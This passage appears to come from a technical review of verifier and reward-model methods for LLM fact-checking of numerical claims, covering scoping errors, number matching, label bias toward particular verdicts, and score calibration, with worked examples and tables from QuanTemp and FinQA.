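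The parser found about 99% of the quantities, but the judging model assessed only 78.3% of them correctly on QuanTemp and 76.8% on FinQA. FinQA traces in this sample averaged 17 quantities, so the model misjudged about four per trace.

One of the misses shows how a judge can repeat the generator's mistake. The generator had to find the ratio of an airline's total flight attendants to its total maintenance personnel. It divided 24,700 by 14,900 and got 1.66, but those numbers came from the table's column for the airline's main operation. The totals, which include regional carriers, are 26,900 and 16,900, and their ratio is 1.59. The judging model found both of the generator's numbers in the table and approved them.

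### Cheaper distilled models

The pipeline calls a large model several times for every trace, so Smink trained small models, based on Llama 3.2 3B, to predict the pipeline's labels directly. They ran about 212 times faster on average. Like VerifierFC, they receive no evidence.

| | QuanTemp | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Traces flagged by the pipeline | 34.6% | 29.2% |
| Traces flagged by the small model | 6.8% | 17.4% |
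| Agreement between the two | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| Agreement if the small model flagged nothing | 65.4% | 70.8% |
| AUROC against the pipeline's labels | 0.61 | 0.75 |

On QuanTemp, the small model agreed with the pipeline no more often than a model that never flagged anything. Its scores were still slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.61. It did better on FinQA, probably because the types of error differed. On QuanTemp, 57% of the misused quantities the pipeline found were extractive, compared with 29% on FinQA. A model without the evidence can't look up where an extractive number came from, but it can sometimes spot a bad calculation or a suspiciously specific figure recalled from memory.

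### Do correctness-trained verifiers notice scoping errors?

Smink also trained an ordinary outcome reward model on whether each trace's final answer was correct, again without the evidence. Comparing its scores for traces with and without scoping errors shows whether a verifier can learn to penalise these errors without labels for them.

The annotator found scoping errors in 11 FinQA traces, only 1 of which had a correct answer (9%), compared with 25 of the 30 traces without one (83%). Training a verifier to predict correct answers on FinQA should therefore strongly reward lower scores for traces with scoping errors, if the verifier can detect them. On QuanTemp, it should provide almost no such reward, because 8 of the 17 traces with a scoping error had a correct answer (47%), close to the 11 of 21 without one (52%).

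For the comparison itself, Smink used the pipeline's labels and fitted the model

scoreᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ · errorᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where i is the question, j is the trace, and errorᵢⱼ is 1 if the pipeline flagged the trace and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ is the average difference in score between flagged and unflagged traces. The analysis allows for the fact that traces for the same question resemble one another. Smink repeated it with different numbers of traces per question, and tested QuanTemp with two kinds of evidence: explanations written by the fact-checkers themselves and passages found by a search.

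| Dataset and evidence | Score difference for flagged traces | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA, full report pages | −0.058 to −0.030 | Significant at every number of traces, from p = 0.029 with one trace to p = 8 × 10⁻¹¹ with 20 |
| QuanTemp, fact-checkers' explanations | −0.046 to −0.013 where significant | Significant with one and 12 traces, but not with four or eight |
| QuanTemp, retrieved passages | No reliable difference | Not significant at any number of traces |

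The last row is the most relevant to automated fact-checking, since a new claim has no fact-checker's explanation. In that setting, the verifier's scores did not reliably indicate whether a trace misused a number.

The FinQA result is statistically solid but small. A drop of 0.058 would take a score from 0.70 to 0.64, which would often leave the order of the traces unchanged. We would also expect a drop of about this size from a verifier that only predicts whether the answer is correct. In a separate run with one trace per question, the pipeline flagged 21.9% of the traces with correct answers and 26.6% of those with wrong ones. Since 67.9% of the valid answers were correct, about 64% of flagged traces had correct answers, compared with about 69% of unflagged ones. That gap of nearly six points is close to the largest difference in scores.

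The true effect is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, the pipeline's labels contain many mistakes, which tend to make any real difference look smaller, so the missing effect on QuanTemp could be partly due to bad labels. Human labels would reduce this problem. Second, the model doesn't isolate comparisons between traces for the same question. Hard questions may produce both more scoping errors and lower scores, which would create a difference even if misused numbers had no effect on the verifier's scores. Comparing traces that answer the same question and reach the same verdict, like A and B, would remove this problem.

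Smink concludes that the verifier is "not fully scoping-blind", which is fair for FinQA if it means only that the scores are slightly lower on average.

### Using scoping labels to choose a trace

If correctness labels don't teach a verifier to penalise scoping errors, a developer can add a separate signal for them. Smink tested this on traces from two generators, with 12 traces per QuanTemp claim and 20 per FinQA question. Some methods discarded traces with suspected scoping errors and then applied the correctness verifier to the rest. Others used a joint model, which gives each trace a correctness score r and a scoping-error risk score z, and combined the two as r − 0.18z.

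The QuanTemp columns give weighted F1 with retrieved passages, and the FinQA columns give the percentage of correct answers. "Qwen" and "Llama" are the base models of the two DeepSeek generators.

| Selection method | QuanTemp, Qwen | QuanTemp, Llama | FinQA, Qwen | FinQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness verifier only | 55.5 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 66.6 |
| Pipeline filter, then correctness verifier | 52.7 | 58.1 | 69.8 | 67.7 |
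| Small-model filter, then correctness verifier | 54.8 | 58.5 | 73.0 | 71.1 |
| Joint model, filter then correctness | 56.2 | 60.3 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Joint model, combined score | 56.5 | 60.0 | 68.7 | 66.7 |

On QuanTemp, the best method gained about one point with either generator, while the pipeline's filter lost nearly three points with the Qwen-based generator. Smink suggests that the filter may be too strict when the evidence is noisy. With the Qwen-based generator, a perfect selector would have reached 76.7 before filtering but only 69.6 after, so the filter removed every correct trace for some claims.

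But even a perfect filter would lower verdict accuracy, for the same reason that rejecting faulty solutions can lower a verifier's best-of-8 accuracy. The annotator found scoping errors behind 42% of correct verdicts, so an accurate filter should remove many of those verdicts. A fall in verdict accuracy therefore doesn't show that the filter is bad at finding scoping errors.

The gains on FinQA are larger, up to five points with the Qwen-based generator and 6.5 with the Llama-based one. With the Qwen-based generator, the small model's filter improved accuracy by 3.7 points, but the pipeline it learned from improved it by only 0.6, so the small model may have learned to recognise something other than scoping errors. About a quarter of the Qwen-based generator's FinQA traces ended without a usable answer, often because the generator repeated itself, and the pipeline flagged 48.3% of such traces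 in the single-trace run. A filter that had learned to avoid rambling traces could well improve accuracy without checking any numbers against their source.

### Training a verifier with the evidence

Smink also trained versions of the small model and the joint model with the evidence in their input, using only QuanTemp. These versions flagged more scoping errors than the ones without evidence, but they agreed no better with the pipeline or the human annotator, except in one case with retrieved passages.

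This result is disappointing, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that adding the passages will be enough. The models learned from the pipeline's labels, so they also learned its mistakes. The order of the input may have mattered too, because the template puts the evidence last, after the claim, verdict, justification and full reasoning. Smink's other verifiers cut off any input beyond 1,024 tokens. If the same limit applied here, long traces would have pushed some or all of the evidence past the cutoff.

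A more informative trial would put the evidence first, train on human labels, and test the verifier on pairs like A and B, with both the original and the swapped Newark passages.

### The remittances example

A trace can also leave out the most important calculation. Chungkham and colleagues use the same remittances claim to illustrate reasoning drift and to showcase VerifierFC. One passage confirmed the claimed total of over KSh 400 billion for 2021, and another gave the total as USD 3,718 million.

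The dollar figure supports the claim only after conversion. At the average exchange rate for 2021, about 109.6 shillings to the dollar,

3,718 million × 109.6 ≈ KSh 407 billion.

The claim is therefore true, but by less than 2%. The total would fall short of KSh 400 billion at an exchange rate below 107.6 shillings to the dollar. The 2020 average of about 106.5 gives KSh 396 billion. Using the previous year's exchange rate would be a scoping error and would make the dollar figure contradict the claim.

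In the trace that VerifierFC selected, the generator writes that the evidence supports the claim and adds, "However, there are minor variations in the wording and units used across different sources." It then gives the verdict True. The printed trace contains no exchange rate, converted amount or dollar figure. The first passage does support the verdict, but the passages look inconsistent until someone converts the dollars, and the generator skips that step by calling the difference in units minor.

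The agreement between the amounts can't be why VerifierFC preferred this trace, because neither the trace nor the rest of the verifier's input contains the figure of USD 3,718 million. If the second passage had given USD 3,118 million (about KSh 342 billion), the passages would disagree by a wide margin, but the same trace would get the same score. VerifierFC did choose the correct verdict, True, over the rejected trace's Conflicting. That is good evidence that it can find a correct verdict, but the example provides no evidence that it can check a currency conversion.

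### Matching numbers, years and units

A short program can easily catch some number errors. The word-frequency system that Sinha and Shrestha built for CheckThat! 2026 counts shared numbers, years and months. It also counts the numbers in the claim that are missing from the trace, and notes percentages and currency signs.

These features would help with several of the errors above. The 2.5% for Brussels appears in neither the claim nor the evidence, so a program could flag it as unsupported. In the Lagos example, the program could flag that a claim about 1999 is being compared with a figure for 2021. For Newark, comparing the dates of Rice's statement and the evidence would show that the evidence is more than a decade too late, which affects both traces A and B.

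But the features can't tell A and B apart.

| Feature | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the trace | 10.3, 80 | 86.3, 80 |
| Numbers shared with the claim | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers shared with the evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Claim numbers missing from the trace | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a percentage | Yes | Yes |

The 86.3 in trace B appears in the Newark evidence, so the match succeeds. Matching only checks that a number is present in the evidence, not what it measures. The airline trace would also pass, because 24,700 and 14,900 are both in the table.

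Matching also raises false alarms. A correctly calculated number often appears nowhere in the evidence. In one FinQA trace, the parser failed to match "$4187.8 million" with "$ 4187.8" in a table, because "in millions" was in the text above the table. A useful matcher has to carry units over from headings, allow for rounding and treat calculated numbers separately.

A check on units could catch the missing step in the remittances trace. If the claim is in shillings and a passage is in dollars, the program can require the trace to include an exchange rate or a converted amount. Counting shared numbers would miss the problem because the trace correctly repeats both 400 billion and 2021.

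Sinha and Shrestha train their classifier on outcome labels rather than using its features as pass-or-fail checks, so an unsupported number lowers the score only if it helps predict a wrong verdict. On QuanTemp, unsupported numbers may be only weakly connected to wrong verdicts. A developer who cares about the justification should report the results of the checks separately from the score.

### Recomputing sums

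A program can also find the calculations in a trace and redo them. One of the traces that Smink prints gives 219,000 divided by 83,000 as "exactly 2.634", but the answer is 2.639. In another, about a fall in the value of some mortgage loans, the generator writes that 1,050 − 1,401 = −315. It uses the correct result, −351, in the next line, so its final percentage is right. The judging model called the whole derivation mathematically valid. A program that redid the subtraction would have caught the error, with far less computation than a 14-billion-parameter model needs.

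Recomputing has the opposite weakness to matching. It checks whether the result follows from the inputs, but not whether the inputs are right. The airline trace passes because 24,700 divided by 14,900 is 1.66, and trace B passes because it contains no incorrect calculation.

To catch these errors, the checker needs a record of what each number measures. For the figure in trace B, the record would be "86.3%, state aid, Newark school budget, 2023–24", which doesn't match the trace's words "local property taxes". For tables, a program can take much of the record from the row and column headings. It could then detect that 24,700 comes from the column for the main operation while the question asks for a total. Working out what each number refers to is harder in ordinary sentences and usually takes a language model. Smink's judging model did this correctly a little over three-quarters of the time.

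A failed recalculation is a good reason to reject or at least correct a trace. Failed matches are less conclusive because some are false alarms, so it makes more sense to send those traces to a person.

### Testing the verifier with altered numbers

The paired test from the previous section can show which number errors lower a verifier's score. Changing the numbers in a mathematics question lowered the scores of two process reward models by an average of 0.85 and 0.45. But those edits made the question visibly conflict with the solution, so they don't show whether a verifier's score would fall when a number that appears in the evidence is attached to the wrong thing.

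We can test each kind of error separately with a longer version of trace A: "Local property taxes supply 10.3% of the school budget. The claim puts their share at 80%. The gap is 69.7 percentage points." The verdict is False and stays False after each edit.

| Edit | Type of error | Number matching | Recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% becomes 13.3%, and the gap becomes 66.7 points | Miscopied number | Catches it | Misses it |
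| 10.3% becomes 86.3%, and the gap becomes 6.3 points | Scoping error | Misses it | Misses it |
| Only the gap changes, to 59.7 points | Arithmetic error | Misses it if it skips calculated numbers | Catches it |

All three edited traces would keep the original trace's outcome label. A verifier that isn't given the passages has a reasonable chance of detecting the third error, but not the first two.

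The second edit is the most useful of the three because simple programs can already find the other two errors, but it needs a control. A gap of six points is a weaker reason to call a claim false than a gap of 70, so the score might fall even if the verifier doesn't track whose share the 86.3% is. The control is to swap the two percentages in the passages. The edited trace then matches the passages, so a verifier that checks numbers against their source should score it above the original.

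## Checking whether some labels are favoured

A verifier can score a trace higher because of the verdict the trace reaches, regardless of the evidence. The mix of training traces can cause this label bias on its own, even if the training works as intended.

### When a trace is uninformative

With outcome labels, the ideal score is the probability that the verdict is correct given everything in the input. If the claim and the justification give no clue about whether the verdict is correct, the ideal score is the share of training traces with that verdict that were correct. This share usually differs from one verdict to another.

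QuanTemp's training set has 1,824 true claims (18%), 5,770 false ones (58%) and 2,341 conflicting ones (24%). *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand et al., 2024) attributes the imbalance to fact-checkers' focus on false information. Suppose a generator writes one trace for each of 100 claims with this mix.

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Trace answers True | Trace answers False | Trace answers Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
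| True (18 claims) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| False (58 claims) | 6 | 35 | 17 |
| Conflicting (24 claims) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share of traces that are correct | 9/20 = 0.45 | 35/45 = 0.78 | 12/35 = 0.34 |

An uninformative trace should therefore score 0.78 if it answers False but only 0.34 if it answers Conflicting. A good justification can make up the difference, but it has to be much better. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score s for a trace with verdict v satisfies

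s/(1 − s) = [πᵥ/(1 − πᵥ)] × [P(text | correct, v)/P(text | wrong, v)],

where πᵥ is the fallback score. The fallback odds are 35 to 10, or 3.5, for False and 12 to 23, or 0.52, for Conflicting. To tie with an uninformative False trace, a Conflicting trace needs a justification that is 6.7 times as common among correct Conflicting traces as among wrong ones.

Resampling the training traces changes these odds. For their language-model verifier, Sinha and Shrestha sampled up to six traces per claim, about two of them correct. Suppose this gives two traces for each verdict on every claim. The three verdicts are then equally common among the traces, but a True trace is correct exactly as often as a claim is true, so the fallback scores become the class shares of 0.18 for True, 0.58 for False and 0.24 for Conflicting.

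After resampling, False still ranks well above the other labels, and Conflicting now ranks above True. The odds for False rise from 4.3 to 6.3 times those for True. The actual numbers would differ, because some claims won't have two traces for every verdict.

Sinha and Shrestha trained their word-frequency verifier with weights that balance correct and incorrect traces overall. Ideally, this weighting multiplies the odds for every verdict by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the advantage of False over the other two verdicts.

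The sample submission from CheckThat! Lab looks like a case of this fallback, since 15 traces have nearly the same justification, but those labelled False scored high and those labelled Conflicting scored low. The gap is far too large for the fallback to explain alone, though. If the scores are log-odds (the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s)), the odds for the lowest-scoring False trace are more than 7,000 times those for the highest-scoring Conflicting trace, compared with 4 to 7 times in the calculations above. The verifier may have treated the claim itself as typical of false ones, or it may have been overconfident.

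Best-of-N also helps whichever verdict has the most traces, even if the verifier doesn't favour that verdict. If nine traces answer False, one answers True and the scores are random, a False trace gets the highest score 90% of the time. With normally distributed scores, the highest of nine scores averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a single score averages the mean.

### How an average can hide a weak label

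Chungkham and colleagues report an F1 score for each verdict. These scores show large differences that are hidden in macro-F1, the plain average of the three. The last row for each generator shows a perfect verifier, which chooses a correct trace whenever there is one.

| Generator and selection rule | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single trace | 40.68 | 63.14 | 37.99 | 47.27 |
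| GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency | 29.70 | 63.20 | 42.33 | 45.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N | 26.30 | 74.82 | 46.51 | 49.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, perfect verifier | 45.34 | 85.37 | 67.19 | 65.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single trace | 33.5 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistency | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-N | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perfect verifier | 63.9 | 85.1 | 69.6 | 72.9 |

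With GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N raised macro-F1 by about two points but lowered F1 on the True label by 14 points. A single trace would therefore have been better for confirming true claims.

These scores don't establish that VerifierFC is biased against True. Self-consistency, which uses no verifier, also cut F1 on True by 11 points. Even a perfect verifier reached an F1 of only 45.34 on True, because a verifier can only select from the verdicts GPT-4o-mini produces. Unless fewer than about 41% of the perfect verifier's True verdicts were correct, GPT-4o-mini produced no True trace for more than half of the true claims.

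F1 doesn't show whether a system gives a verdict too rarely or too often. The test set has 474 true claims. A system that answered True 96 times and was right 75 times would have an F1 of 26.3 for True, and so would a system that answered True 667 times and was right 150 times. The first system answers True too rarely and the second far too often, but either is compatible with the F1 scores for False and Conflicting in the best-of-N row.

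With Llama 3.1 8B, F1 rose for all three verdicts, and most for True, so VerifierFC doesn't lower F1 for True with every generator. Chungkham trained it on traces by Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have learned how often that generator's True verdicts are correct. If the same verifier also scored GPT-4o-mini's traces, it would have applied that rate to a generator that may use the label differently.

Applying the verifier to fewer claims recovered much of the loss. Chungkham and colleagues tested a version that uses best-of-N only for claims it classifies as complex and generates a single trace for the rest. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 on True was 36.16 and its macro-F1 was 51.00, the best of any practical method they tried with that generator.

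### Changing only the verifier

Prakash provides better evidence that a verifier can affect one label much more than the others. All versions used the same generator, but one scored each trace with the fine-tuned verifier and another prompted DeepSeek-R1 7B, a general reasoning model, to do the scoring.

| Selection on QuanTemp | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 33.03 | 50.23 | 36.54 | 39.93 |
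| Best-of-15, fine-tuned verifier | 40.05 | 68.20 | 46.23 | 51.49 |
| Best-of-15, prompted DeepSeek-R1 | 39.09 | 60.77 | 24.54 | 41.46 |

Changing the verifier lowered F1 on Conflicting by almost 22 points and F1 on True by only one. This gap is too large to come from each version sampling its own traces. When Prakash repeated best-of-15 with the fine-tuned verifier on new traces, F1 on Conflicting was 43.94, only about two points lower than before. The problem is again not visible in macro-F1, which rose slightly from a single trace to best-of-15 with DeepSeek-R1.

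The prompt may be the cause. It allows a high score for a Conflicting trace only if the justification explicitly explains why the evidence is mixed, ambiguous or insufficient. It also discourages high scores for vague or hedged justifications, and even a well-reasoned justification for Conflicting is likely to sound hedged. Rewriting the prompt to apply the same standard to each verdict would test this explanation.

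F1 on Conflicting was higher, at 29.53, when Prakash let the system stop early, after about five traces per claim instead of 15. That fits a verifier that underrates Conflicting, because such a bias lowers F1 more when the verifier has more traces to choose from. But the fine-tuned verifier could instead favour Conflicting too much. Prakash lists bias towards particular labels as a possible weakness but doesn't test for it.

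### The Georgia Tech results

In CheckThat! 2026, the systems built by Sinha and Shrestha did very well on false claims and very badly on conflicting ones.

| English test set | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, best-of-N | 72.42 | 88.77 | 12.74 | 58.98 |
| Language model, claims split into sub-claims | 64.68 | 89.34 | 13.33 | 55.79 |
| Word frequencies, scores pooled by verdict | 70.44 | 87.88 | 18.02 | 58.78 |

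A system that answered Conflicting for every claim would score higher than an F1 of 12.74 if at least 7% of the test claims were conflicting. Sinha and Shrestha don't give the class counts for this test set, but 18% of claims were conflicting in the previous year's English test set.

The three class scores in the first row average 57.98, not 58.98. Either the macro-F1 or one of the class scores must be wrong. If the macro-F1 is wrong, the word-frequency system was actually ahead by 0.8 points.

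Sinha and Shrestha suggest that the word-frequency system did better on Conflicting because it pools scores by verdict. That is possible, but the two systems also differ in their verifiers, inputs and training samples. Applying both selection rules to the same scores would show how much pooling contributes.

Their best Arabic system had a much higher macro-F1 of 84.85, but the Arabic test set has no conflicting claims, so this is an average over two verdicts instead of three. Averaging only True and False for the English language model gives 80.6, which removes most of the apparent gap. (Even this comparison is rough, because the English system could still confuse conflicting claims with true or false ones.)

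The same thing happened in the 2025 competition, where one team's system had a macro-F1 of 96.15 in Arabic and 50.34 in Spanish. V, Setty and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, attribute the high Arabic score partly to the lack of a "conflicting" class, which they left out because such claims were too rare in the Arabic sources. The mix of labels also varies by language. False claims make up 80% of the Spanish training set and 56% of the Arabic one, so a verifier trained on one language may have the wrong fallback scores for another.

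### Which way do verifiers lean?

Verifiers for mathematical steps tend to favour the label "correct". *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A single wrong step is enough to make a solution incorrect. The paper finds that existing process reward models accept too many wrong steps, and it attributes this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

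Scoring an uninformative step at 0.73 minimises cross-entropy because 73% of such steps are correct, so the loss isn't necessarily the problem. But a developer who accepts every step scoring above 0.5 will accept all the uninformative ones.

A verifier for medical reasoning also leaned towards accepting steps. *MedPRMBench* (2026) measures the gap between a verifier's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, within solutions that contain an error. Its own trained verifier accepted 95.2% of correct steps and caught 75.7% of wrong ones, a gap of 19.5 points. In signal-detection terms, this gives c = −0.48 and d′ = 2.36, so the verifier is about as lenient as the judges of images were without an explanation but far better at telling right from wrong. Some general models prompted to criticise the steps leaned strongly towards accepting them, and others leaned strongly towards rejecting them.

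*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in language models that judge other models' outputs. These judges recognise most correct outputs but miss many wrong ones. Voting among several judges doesn't solve this, because they share the bias. Letting a minority of judges veto an output works better but still has limits.

But some models lean towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neutral questions with questions about whether the model agrees. For Mistral-Small-24B, asking whether it agreed raised the number of correct negative answers by 181% and the number of wrong ones by 42%. Both numbers fell when it was asked whether it disagreed, which reverses the meaning of "no". This suggests a preference for the word "no" itself. Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation less well, because both numbers rose in the "disagree" version too.

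The direction of the bias can change with the subject. For the small model that Rao and Callison-Burch trained, the most common error was excess caution on scientific claims and excess leniency on general ones. A developer therefore has to measure the particular verifier's bias on the kind of claims it will score.

### Swapping the verdict

The most direct test is to keep the justification the same, change the stated verdict and score both versions. This is easy with verifiers like VerifierFC, which take the verdict and the justification as separate inputs. The researcher should first remove sentences such as "the claim is therefore false" from the justification, because they would contradict the new verdict.

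The verdict should still matter. The justification in Newark trace A supports False, so its score should fall when the verdict becomes True. To separate this proper response from label bias, the test needs justifications for both verdicts. Suppose a verifier gives these average scores:

| Justification | Stated verdict False | Stated verdict True |
|---|---|---|
| Supports False | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Supports True | 0.40 | 0.60 |

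In log-odds, stating False instead of True raises the score by 5.14 when the justification supports False and lowers it by 0.81 when the justification supports True. The average of the two changes, (5.14 − 0.81)/2 = 2.2, is the verifier's bias towards False. Half the difference between them, (5.14 + 0.81)/2 = 3.0, measures how much the justification affects the score. This effect is larger than the bias, so the correct verdict scores higher in both rows, and a test of verdict accuracy would miss the bias. The set should contain equal numbers of true and false claims, because otherwise the apparent bias could partly reflect correct judgements about the claims.

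Scoring each label with an uninformative justification measures the fallback scores directly. A sentence that only restates the claim is a better choice than "The passages contain nothing about this", which is a good reason to answer Conflicting because that label covers incomplete evidence. An empty justification would also work in principle, but it is unlike anything in the training data, so the scores may be erratic.

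Changing the justification while keeping the claim and verdict the same would show whether the Georgia Tech language model's input contains only the claim and verdict. If it does, the score won't change.

For a judge that answers yes or no, researchers should also reverse the question. A judge that answers "no" to "Is this justification sound?" should answer "yes" to "Does this justification contain an error?" If it answers "no" to both, it may simply be biased towards that answer.

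### Comparing equally sound traces

Researchers can also use a reference set to check for favoured labels in unedited traces. They can take the traces that human annotators judged sound and compare the average log-odds for those that answer True, False and Conflicting. If the score measures only soundness, the three averages should be about the same. With 50 sound traces per verdict and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the margin of error for the difference between two verdicts is about 0.8, so this test would detect only a fairly large bias.

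However, sound traces may be easier to recognise for some verdicts than for others. One contradictory figure can be enough to show that a claim is false, but a trace with the verdict True has to support every part of the claim. Matching claims by the number of facts they contain would make the comparison fairer.

### Reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often a system returns each verdict for each correct verdict. It shows whether true claims are being labelled False or Conflicting, and whether the system overuses a label. To isolate the verifier's effect, researchers should keep only the claims whose traces include both right and wrong verdicts, because the verifier can't affect whether the final verdict is correct on any other claim.

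A verifier can look strongly biased towards one label when most of the gap in accuracy between labels comes from the generator. Suppose 200 true claims and 600 false claims remain, and the verifier chooses the right verdict for 80 of the true claims (40%) and 480 of the false ones (80%). If 30% of the traces for the true claims end in True and 70% of the traces for the false claims end in False, choosing a trace at random would be right 30% and 70% of the time. The verifier therefore improves on chance by ten points for both labels.

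Average accuracy can also hide a preference for one label. A judge that always answers "yes" is right on every sound trace and wrong on every unsound one, so the average of its two accuracies is 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) instead uses the lower of the two, so such a judge scores zero.

The error rates also make it possible to correct totals. Let q₁ be the share of correct items that a judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong items that it rejects. If it accepts a share p of all items, the estimated share that is really correct is

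(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from a set of human labels. If a verifier with the medical verifier's rates above accepted 60% of steps, only about 50% of all steps would be correct. This method corrects the estimated share of correct steps but doesn't identify which accepted steps are wrong.

### When a base rate is justified

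It is sometimes right to base a score on the base rate. If a developer wants to predict the fact-checkers' verdict, and 78% of False traces are correct, 0.78 is the best score for a False trace when there is no other useful information about it.

But this justification depends on the mix of claims. Suppose the invented generator from the start of the section makes the same errors on a set with equal numbers of true, false and conflicting claims. The fallback scores should then be 0.62 for True, 0.57 for False and 0.44 for Conflicting. A verifier trained on the original mix would still favour False, although True traces are now the most reliable. The mix could realistically change in this way, because readers who send claims to a newspaper may well submit more true ones than professional fact-checkers choose to examine.

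A base rate also doesn't help measure soundness. Whether a trace uses the right figure for Newark's property taxes doesn't depend on how often other traces with the same verdict were correct. Even a well-justified preference for False is therefore label bias when someone reads the score as a measure of reasoning.

### Corrections and their costs

Developers can make every fallback score 0.5 by balancing correct and incorrect traces within each verdict. In the invented example, they could keep nine correct and nine incorrect True traces, ten of each for False and 12 of each for Conflicting, and discard the other 38 of the 100 traces. Weighting the traces instead keeps all 100 but gives each of the ten incorrect False traces 3.5 times the weight of a correct False trace, which makes training more sensitive to mistakes in those few labels. Neither method stops the verifier from learning that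 certain kinds of claims are usually false.

It takes less work to leave the verifier unchanged and subtract each verdict's average log-odds from its scores. With the original fallback scores, the averages for uninformative traces would be 1.25 for False and −0.65 for Conflicting. A False trace with a score of 0.90 would then drop to 0.72, while a Conflicting trace with a score of 0.60 would rise to 0.74 and rank higher. The averages should be calculated from uninformative justifications or from equally sound traces. If they are calculated from all traces, the correction also penalises a verdict whose traces are actually better.

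Both corrections can lower verdict accuracy when the base rates of the labels stay the same. For claims with QuanTemp's label mix and no useful evidence, always answering False is right 58% of the time, while choosing among the three verdicts with equal probability is right 33% of the time. A developer who needs both a verdict and a measure of reasoning could use the original score to choose the verdict and report the corrected score separately as the measure of reasoning.

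Pooling scores by verdict addresses the advantage of having more traces only if the scores are averaged. If they are summed, five False traces at 0.40 beat two Conflicting traces at 0.90, by 2.00 to 1.80. Averaging reverses that result, although an average of one or two traces is less reliable than an average of five. Neither method removes a bias that raises the score of every False trace.

When Sinha and Shrestha tuned their pooling rule on validation data, the best settings were the largest values they tried for both the number of scores per verdict and the bonus for extra traces. This suggests that the number of traces helped predict the verdict, but such a bonus can only hurt a verdict that the generator rarely proposes.

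One example in Prakash is the claim that the USMCA trade deal would add half a point of GDP and 180,000 jobs a year. Fact-checkers rated it Conflicting. Nine traces answered True, with scores of about 0.87 to 0.97, and six answered Conflicting, with scores of about 0.76 to 0.985. Best-of-N returned Conflicting because the highest-scoring trace gave that answer. Adding up the scores would have returned the wrong verdict, True, with a total of at least 7.8 against at most 5.9 for Conflicting.

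## Checking whether the score can be read as a probability

In the USMCA example, Prakash's verifier gave about 0.985 to a trace that answered Conflicting and about 0.97 to one that answered True. At least one of those verdicts is wrong, yet both scores would mean near certainty if read as probabilities. Best-of-N can still work with such scores because it uses only their order. But an editor who publishes every trace scored above 0.9, or a program that stops sampling once one verdict is far enough ahead, relies on their actual values.

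A score is calibrated for an event if the event happens as often as the score predicts:

P(event | score = s) = s.

If the score is read as the probability of a correct verdict, 80% of the traces that score 0.8 should have a correct verdict. This property, calibration, is separate from discrimination, which is how well the score separates traces with correct verdicts from those with incorrect ones. A verifier can have either property without the other.

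### Three measures on one example

Suppose a verifier gives 100 traces a score of 0.9, and 70 of them have the correct verdict. It gives another 100 a score of 0.3, and 30 of those have the correct verdict. The score of 0.3 is calibrated, but the score of 0.9 is 0.2 too high. Let sᵢ be the score of trace i, rᵢ its outcome label (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not), and n the number of traces.

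The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)².

For a trace scored 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 if the trace is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average squared error is 0.25 for the traces scored 0.9 and 0.21 for those scored 0.3, so the Brier score is 0.23.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the traces into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct traces:

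ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|.

Here it is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

AUROC, the earlier measure of discrimination, counts ties as half. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong trace, the correct one scores higher in 4,900 and ties in 4,200, so

AUROC = 0.49 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.70.

The table shows what happens to the three measures when different numbers replace 0.9 and 0.3.

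| Scores for the two groups | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (original) | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (calibrated) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.81 and 0.09 (squared) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 0.009 and 0.003 (divided by 100) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (constant) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

As the last row shows, a verifier that gives every trace the same score, equal to the overall share of correct verdicts, has a perfect ECE but cannot tell traces apart. The Brier score penalises this, but it combines calibration and the ability to tell traces apart in one number, so it makes sense to report all three measures.

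### Calibrated for verdicts, wrong about soundness

Now suppose that only 40 of the 100 traces in the higher-scoring group are sound. Another 30 reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning, like Newark trace B, which used the state's share of the budget instead of the local one. After recalibration, every trace in the group scores 0.7, which matches the share with a correct verdict but is 30 percentage points above the share that are sound. As a forecast of soundness, 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.33 on this group, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

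More outcome labels would not help, because 0.7 is already the correct probability that the final answer is right. A developer who wants a probability of soundness has to recalibrate against soundness labels, which would change 0.7 to 0.4. That figure would still be only an average over the traces that scored 0.7, so a sound trace A and an unsound trace B with that score would both get 0.4.

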